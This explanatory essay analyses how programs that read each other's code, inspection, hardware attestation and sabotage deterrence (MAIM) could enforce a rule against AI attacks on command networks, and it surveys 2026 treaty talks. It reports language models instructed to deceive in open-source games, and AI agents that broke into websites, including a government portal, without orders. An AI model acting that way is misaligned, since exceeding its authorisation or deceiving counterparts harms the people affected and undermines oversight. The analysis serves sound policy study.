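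The circular reasoning can lead only to restraint, not to mutual attack, because FairBot needs a proof before it will hold back and needs none to attack. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this result. The two FairBots need not be identical programs, and can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. If the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never holds back against an opponent that attacks it.

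However, FairBot cooperates even with a program that would cooperate with anybody. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a wasted opportunity, so they designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what B gets against each type of program. CliqueBot is their name for the program that compares texts.

| B submits | A uses CliqueBot | A uses FairBot | A uses PrudentBot |
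|---|---|---|---|
| Always attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always hold back | −1.2 | 1 | −1.2 |
| A's program, written differently | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" argues for PrudentBot, which defects against unconditional cooperators, over FairBot, which cooperates with them. This makes sense if only the payoffs matter. The paper compares an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus, which nobody feels obliged to repay for not making them sicker. Between two states, however, PrudentBot's policy would mean attacking an opponent because it is peaceful, which the restraint rule is supposed to prevent. FairBot would therefore suit A and B better.

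Barasz and colleagues claim to have shown only that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. They note that a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to a certain length also works, but that the search might take impossibly long. They also call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial.

### What has to be true outside the program

The code that A reads must be the code that B runs, which A can establish only by inspecting the deployed system. That code must also stay unchanged. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists later modification and code that nobody can fully inspect among the problems for program equilibrium. If B can replace its program after A has read it, B has made an ordinary promise, and the commitment problem returns.

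A notice period would help. Suppose each side's program accepts a change only after 24 hours and tells the other side about it at once. If B removes its restraint, both sides become free to attack at the same moment, so B can expect 0 instead of 1. B gains nothing from the change unless the extra day helps it prepare better than A. But the delay would hold up urgent repairs to a faulty program.

B must also be unable to attack before A's program has finished reading. The programs protect neither side during the exchange, so an attack is worth Q × h, as it was without programs. If h is 1.2 and an attack has a 90 percent chance of success, B would rather attack during the exchange than complete it. The two sides should therefore exchange programs in a calm period, when a surprise attack would probably fail.

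A commander who can overrule the program can also order the attack that it forbids, so B has to trust the commander as well as the code. But governments want a person to be able to intervene, and people should be able to shut off a program that mistakenly starts a war. A one-way override would resolve part of this conflict. People could stop any attack at once, but they could not order one on the command network without going through the notice period.

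Even then, B could attack the network with missiles that its program does not control. Patell and Guest raise the same difficulty, arguing that weapons that fire only in response to an attack reassure an opponent only if they make up a large enough share of the arsenal.

### Neural networks and readable code

The neural networks in modern AI systems depend on billions of numerical weights, so reading one is not enough to tell what it will do, as it was for the programs discussed so far. FairBot attacks unless it finds a proof that the other side will hold back, and it would be unlikely to find one for a neural network. Two states that used FairBots to judge each other's networks could therefore start a war even if both networks were peaceful.

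A and B could instead put a short, readable program between the network and its weapons. The network would propose attacks, and the program would block any attack on the other side's command network as long as the other side ran the same program. Since both sides could install identical copies, comparing the texts would be enough. The scheme's weakness is that the short program has to recognise a forbidden target. If it relies on the network to identify which satellite carries B's orders, a mistake by the network can still lead to a forbidden attack.

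A party can also have a language model write the program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder for models to judge.

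An error rate of 12 percent would be within the 16 percent limit calculated earlier, and newer models would probably do better. But people wrote the tested strategies for research, while A would be reading code from a rival trying to deceive it. The test also covered only ten rounds, so a program that cooperated for ten rounds and attacked in the eleventh would have counted as cooperative.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. A program could read its opponent's code before acting. After each ten-round match, the models saw the code and the results and could rewrite their own programs. Some had instructions to maximise their score honestly, some to use deception where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. Only the deceptive models used feints, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents.

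This suggests that readable code makes deception less profitable, at least between equally capable models, but it does not show that transparency is enough for peace. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier experiment in which AI agents that learned by trial and error failed to settle on cooperation, even though they could inspect each other. In their own games, a betrayed model could change its program for the next match, whereas A might not recover from an attack on its command network.

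### Revealing enough without revealing too much

Source code can contain military secrets. If B reads A's program to check that it is restrained, B may also learn how to break into it. Fearon describes a similar dilemma before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked immediately. Japan might have won concessions by convincing Russia of its strength, but explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan.

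DiGiovanni and Clifton study this problem using an example of two countries disputing territory. Country 2 may be strong or weak, and it has a vulnerable site in one of two places. Suppose Country 1 would gain 2 by attacking the right place and lose 3 by attacking the wrong one. If it thinks both places are equally likely, an attack would lose it 0.5 on average, so it attacks neither. Inspectors could confirm that Country 2 is strong, but they would also find the vulnerable site, so a strong Country 2 refuses to let them in. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 is probably weak, it offers too little to settle the dispute, and they go to war.

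DiGiovanni and Clifton propose *conditional disclosure* as a solution. Country 2 uses a program that reveals the country's secrets only to a program already committed to the agreed settlement, which includes not attacking the weak point. Anyone who submits a different program learns nothing and is punished. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. These outcomes include ones in which private information causes no unnecessary war.

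Their proof assumes that disclosures are always true and commitments always hold, and they say current systems lack these abilities. Applied to A and B, the scheme also requires that a bound program be unable to pass what it learns to anyone who is not bound. If an officer on A's side can copy B's code out of the system, B has revealed its weak point in return for a promise.

### The race to commit first

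Being able to make binding commitments can cause conflict, because each side wants to bind itself to terms that favour it. Suppose A and B could settle their dispute evenly, which is worth 1 to each. B instead commits its program to attack unless A makes a concession that leaves B with 1.3 and A with 0.7. If A reads the program before committing itself, it does better to concede than to fight, which would give it 0. But A could have made the same demand first, and if both sides commit to it before reading the other's program, both attack.

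Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, uses the term "commitment race" for a situation in which each side has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully or learned much about its opponent. A side may even prefer not to learn about its opponent's threats, since the opponent has less reason to threaten a program that ignores them. Fast AI systems could make such commitments before their governments knew that a dispute existed.

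Neither FairBot nor conditional disclosure solves this problem. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like theirs can turn a conflict into a bargaining problem without showing how to settle it, and DiGiovanni and Clifton's result allows both fair and lopsided agreements.

*Boomerang*, a proposal written during a research training programme, would require a delay before any commitment became binding. When the delay ended, each party could confirm or withdraw its commitment, and could make its choice depend on what the others decided. In the example, A and B would discover that they had both demanded a concession, and each could withdraw on condition that the other did. *Boomerang* claims to prevent only some races, and only if the parties adopt it. B gains an advantage if it secretly binds itself before the delay begins and A then sees that B can no longer withdraw.

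A and B would have less to gain from racing each other if they agreed on equal terms in advance. A rule that neither side attacks the other's command network leaves little to bargain over. But if a satellite carries both orders and drone video, whichever side defined its status first could gain a considerable advantage.

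## Verification and enforcement when the rule is in software

Even if A and B agree on equal terms and write them into their programs, A still has to find out whether B is following them and decide what to do if B is not. Both tasks are harder with software than they were with missiles.

A has to establish four things, and success at one does not make up for failure at another. A has to know which system B has deployed, because B could show inspectors a restrained program and run another on its own servers. A also has to know what rule that system follows, including what it counts as part of a command network, and whether B has altered it since the last check. If something attacks A's network anyway, A has to work out who caused the attack.

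A may also have many systems to check. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, writes for the Arms Control Association that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that a huge number of other networks and sensors feed into them or could. If B's forces are as complicated, A must inspect more than the one program that B calls its cyber weapon. Shanahan also expects it to be much easier to direct advanced AI agents towards a task than to enforce prohibitions on them, and a restraint rule consists of prohibitions.

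### Counting missiles and checking programs

Under New START, inspectors could count physical objects. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Between inspections, each side could use satellites to look for new silos, which take months or years to build.

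Cheating on a limit like this brings an advantage only slowly. If B secretly added five missiles a month to its 700, it would have 760 after a year, about 9 percent too many, and A would have had that year to notice. But if B sends its drones an update that removes the ban on attacking command networks, all of them can attack those networks the same evening. B can also restore the old program before an inspector arrives.

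States sometimes accept limits that they can check only imperfectly, as they have with missiles. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and the war in Ukraine disrupted them again, which left both countries relying largely on their own intelligence. An earlier treaty, in force from 2003 to 2011, had fewer monitoring measures than the one signed in 1991. But the two countries could still photograph each other's silos by satellite, which isn't possible with B's code.

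### How often inspections find a hidden change

Suppose B has secretly removed the ban from its program, and each inspection has a 20 percent chance of finding the change. The chance that five inspections all miss it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 67 percent. With 18 inspections, the number New START allowed a year, the chance of finding it is about 98 percent.

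This helps A only if the change stays in place while the inspections go on. If B makes the change and attacks before the first inspection, A will not find it in time. Surprise visits do not help much when B can act quickly. If inspectors arrive at random about once a month, and B needs an hour between making the change and attacking, the inspectors have roughly a 1 in 700 chance of arriving during that hour. Even if they did, they would miss the change four times out of five.

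A delay works better than extra inspections. If B's program accepts changes only after a waiting period, like the notice period suggested for programs that read each other, A can inspect during that period. Five inspections would again find a bad change 67 percent of the time, but now before it could do any harm. A would then have to verify that B cannot bypass the delay, which requires examining less than the whole program.

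The 67 percent also depends on the inspections being independent. If the inspectors' method can detect only a fifth of the ways to hide a change, using it five times detects no more of them. A would do better to send five teams with different methods.

Inspectors can also accuse B wrongly. Suppose A thinks there is a 5 percent chance that B is cheating, and an inspection raises a false alarm on an honest program 2 percent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, a single inspection would on average raise 10 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so an alarm would be right only about a third of the time. Over 18 inspections, an honest B would have a 30 percent chance of facing at least one false accusation. A therefore needs some way to follow up an alarm before punishing B.

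### When inspection itself creates a danger

More thorough inspection would improve these figures, but B has a reason to refuse it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that agreements to limit arms have been exceedingly rare, even though both sides could save money they waste on arms races, mainly because such agreements need monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. The information that inspectors collect may also reveal other capabilities or targets, according to the Belfer Center's notice for a talk by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

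Suppose that A inspects part of B's network, and its chance of finding a forbidden program equals the share it inspects. If B gains as much from undetected cheating as it loses by being caught, A has to inspect more than half the network to deter it. But inspection also shows A where the network is weak. A surprise attack by A would succeed 40 percent of the time without any inspection, and each tenth of the network inspected adds 4 percentage points. B fears that A may be predatory and value victory 1.5 times as much as peace, in which case A would attack once its chance of success passed two thirds. A's chance reaches that level when it has inspected two thirds of the network, so B can safely allow inspection up to that point. An agreement to inspect 60 percent would therefore suit both sides.

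If each tenth adds 6 points instead, B can show A only 44 percent, which is too little to deter cheating. No amount of inspection is then acceptable to both, even if both would like the rule and neither plans to break it.

President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of the 1950s, which would have let the superpowers photograph each other's territory from the air, ran into this difficulty. According to War on the Rocks, it promised the United States a large gain in intelligence at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding how weak the Soviet Union was. A Soviet refusal therefore did not prove that Soviet leaders were planning an attack. Similarly, B might refuse to let A inspect its network because B has only one backup link and wants to hide that from A.

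States with small forces have less room to compromise between inspection and security. A state with 30 spare headquarters can show inspectors three and keep 27 secret, but a state with only three would have no secret ones left. For this reason, Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, expects inspection to be harder to combine with security in South Asia or the Middle East.

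Coe and Vaynman explain why arms control agreements are rare, but some do exist, and they differ greatly in how much inspection they allow. In her later book, Vaynman partly explains these agreements through domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leaders or by social unrest can make arms control possible. Patell and Guest, by contrast, treat a change of leaders as a reason to doubt promises. The two views may be compatible, since a state that is unsure who will govern its rival next year has less reason to rely on trust and more reason to ask for inspections.

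A and B can make more inspections acceptable in two ways. They can protect their networks well enough that knowing the layout does not help an attacker, or they can find inspections that verify the rule and reveal little else.

### Tools for checking AI systems

Several proposals of the second kind rely on hardware. Programs are easy to copy and hide, but large AI models need specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest treating advanced AI chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. They designed most of their chip measures to stop smuggling to terrorists and small hostile states, so A and B would have to adapt them.

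The most relevant measure is *remote attestation*. In a typical version, a protected part of the chip computes a short code from the program the chip has loaded. Changing even one character of the program changes the code. The chip signs the code with a secret key and sends it to a checker, who compares it with the code of the agreed program. The checker can tell whether the programs match without seeing anything else the chip is doing. In the scheme Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a chip that fails to confirm its status can stop working.

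| Tool | What A could confirm | What A still would not know | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks, which time signals from known points | The chip is within tens to hundreds of kilometres of where B says it is | What the chip is running | Proposed as a firmware update |
| Remote attestation | The chip runs the agreed program and nobody has tampered with it | What B's other chips are running | Builds on security features that some AI chips already have |
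| Limits on which chips can connect | B has not joined declared chips into a larger, unauthorised cluster | What a small group of chips is doing | Proposed |
| Tamper-evident cameras | Declared chips are still in the building | What they are computing | In use for nuclear verification |
| AI inspectors | Whether code and commands in the facility follow the rule | Whether the inspector itself is sound | Speculative |

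Only the cameras have a track record in arms control, and they check what is easiest to verify. Companies already protect their data with the security features that attestation relies on, but a company that rents out chips is not usually trying to deceive its customers with the resources of a state. Hendrycks and colleagues describe no trial of the other tools against a government determined to cheat, and they say the chip measures are not meant to provide perfect security.

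Verification could give one side a large first-strike advantage if that side controls the checks. If chips need regular permission from an authority that A runs, A could switch off B's defences an hour before an attack. B would therefore have to insist that a failed check only notifies both governments, or that no single country can withhold permission.

AI inspectors would address Coe and Vaynman's problem most directly. An AI system would go through B's code and commands on site and report only whether B is complying. The two sides could then erase the AI, while a human inspector would remember B's secrets. In the earlier example, an inspector that revealed less would bring the 6 points back to 4 or lower, making an agreement possible again. But A would worry that B had tampered with the inspector, and B would worry that A had hidden a way for it to send out more than the verdict. They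 would probably have to build it together and each keep a copy to compare. The inspector would also need to read hostile code better than the models Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested.

B could pass every test on its declared chips and still attack with undeclared ones. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres. That is plausible for the huge ones that train leading models, but once trained, a model for breaking into networks might run on far fewer chips in an ordinary-looking office building. Chips also have civilian uses, and Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology. B would be reluctant to open every bank and hospital that uses AI to A's inspectors.

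None of the tools lets A reliably identify who caused an attack. B could offer a signed record of everything its declared system did on the night of the attack. That might clear the declared system, but it would not rule out that B had used an undeclared one or paid somebody else to attack.

### What happens after a violation

Finding a violation deters B only if A responds to it. In an August 2026 paper, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States usually does not respond. It says the United States is reluctant to call out violations because it cares so much about keeping negotiations going, and that it continues to observe agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

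If A doesn't always respond to the cheating it detects, the penalty has to be much heavier. Suppose A detects cheating 67 percent of the time. If it always responds, a penalty half as large as the gain B hopes for is enough to make cheating unprofitable. If A responds to only half the violations it finds, B faces a penalty about a third of the time, and the penalty has to be twice as large as the gain. A therefore benefits as much from responding reliably as from inspecting better.

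But every false alarm would also trigger an automatic response. Abandoning the rule is a poor penalty for small violations, because A would lose the protection it wanted. A could instead suspend trade in chips or demand extra inspections, and keep following the rule while it investigates. This works if A finds a forbidden program before B uses it. Once B has disabled A's command network, there may be nobody left who can decide on penalties.

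### Enforcing restraint by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break AI treaties that are not backed by force, because militaries want the abilities such treaties would forbid and each side would fear the other's secret work. They propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They think the leading AI powers already deter each other this way and should deliberately maintain that deterrence.

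A rival would start with espionage. If it decided to act, hackers or bribed insiders could secretly sabotage a model's training so that it performed worse than its makers hoped. The rival could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. Most of these attacks would be preventive, since the targeted AI would be a future danger rather than an immediate one. A's readiness to attack early is supposed to keep B within limits.

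MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but a state with a secure second strike can wait until after an attack to retaliate. Under MAIM, A has to act before B's project succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late. A's threat is also believable only if sabotage would leave A better off than waiting. Suppose A sees a 20 percent chance that B's project will lead to domination, which A counts as a loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting is then 20. Sabotage has a 30 percent chance of starting a war, which A counts as a loss of 50, so the risk of war alone is an expected loss of 15. If sabotage stops B's project half the time, the remaining risk of domination adds 10, for a total of 25, and A should wait; if it works 80 percent of the time, that risk adds only 4, for a total of 19, and A should go ahead. B can do the same calculation, and will take the threat seriously only if it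 thinks that sabotage is reliable and unlikely to lead to war.

Fear of such a war is the main reason for doubting MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. They think it particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use such AI to dominate others. They still include carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make physical strikes unnecessary. To reduce the danger of escalation, they also want both sides to know in advance which action will bring which response, and recommend building data centres far from cities. These measures should limit the damage if both sides read the situation correctly, but help less if B treats the first act of sabotage as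 the start of a larger attack.

A also has to know when B has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies is easy, since a software flaw in an iPhone or a workplace chat program would be enough. They add that the threat of sabotage would let A demand inspections instead of guessing. Fear of sabotage gives B a reason to accept inspectors, one that Coe and Vaynman's argument leaves out. But in the earlier example only about a third of alarms were correct, so if A sabotaged B after every alarm, about two out of three attacks would hit a state that had kept the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds and watching rival projects among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

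Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, because this gives a saboteur cover. But they also say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. If B mistakes A's covert attack for a bug, B learns nothing about what A will tolerate. B may also mistake a real bug for an attack and retaliate.

B might try to escape the threat by moving its data centres underground. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals could attack during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues would like states to agree formally not to fortify data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

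For A and B, this conflicts with using protected forces to calm a fearful rival. A state can in principle leave the data centre where it trains new models open to sabotage while protecting the network through which it commands its forces. But if B's data centre and command network depend on the same building or power plant, A would break the rule protecting the network by sabotaging the data centre.

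MAIM also works better against large projects than small changes. Training a leading model takes a lot of equipment and time, so a rival can watch it happening and act before it is finished. A rival would have no such opportunity with an update that removes one prohibition from B's existing drones.

### Treaties and talks in November 2026

No treaty has replaced New START. According to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), the United States and Russia reportedly had an informal understanding when the treaty expired to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. Even then, they showed little agreement about what a successor should contain. The two countries still carry out several older measures to reduce nuclear risk.

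The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* looks for steps that could follow the November declaration by the United States, China and Russia. Its most practical suggestions need no inspections. The three could agree to announce missile launches in advance, as Russia already does with each of the other two. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it voluntarily gave notice of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China could also set up a 24-hour crisis centre like those in the United States and Russia. It might accept a shared limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since it is unlikely to reach that number, but the limit could become unstable without formal verification.

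China has proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Critics have called the proposal unenforceable. Inspectors have nothing to count when they check a promise not to strike first, and much the same is true of the rule between A and B.

The talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have also produced no binding limits. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules for weapons that can kill without human control (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention requires all 128 members to agree (Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN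 talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026).

The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the possibility of a binding instrument is "still open". A binding instrument is unlikely while the largest military powers object, because the talks require consensus, and some observers want to move them outside the convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. A treaty among those states could set a standard, but it would not bind a rival that stayed out. Even a strong treaty might not cover the rule between A and B, because the talks concern lethal weapons and an AI system that shuts down a command network may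 kill nobody directly.

In a narrower agreement, the United States and China will set up a communication channel for AI incidents, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 after a summit in Washington (The New Indian Express, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Such a channel could help establish who caused an attack and whether they meant to, which is what inspections are worst at determining. Earlier that year, OpenAI's agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal, although nobody had ordered an attack on them. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubted that Washington or Beijing would know how to assure the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate.

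Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed plans on 10 November for a direct channel to report serious incidents, but did not say whether it was operational, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The Shenzhen summit the following week brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

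An investor quoted before the summit asked who would sit at each end of the line and what would count as an incident. An incident could have been a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards on AI, but when a reporter asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. An officer who found a foreign AI agent in a command network that night would have had no agreed way to tell whether to report it.
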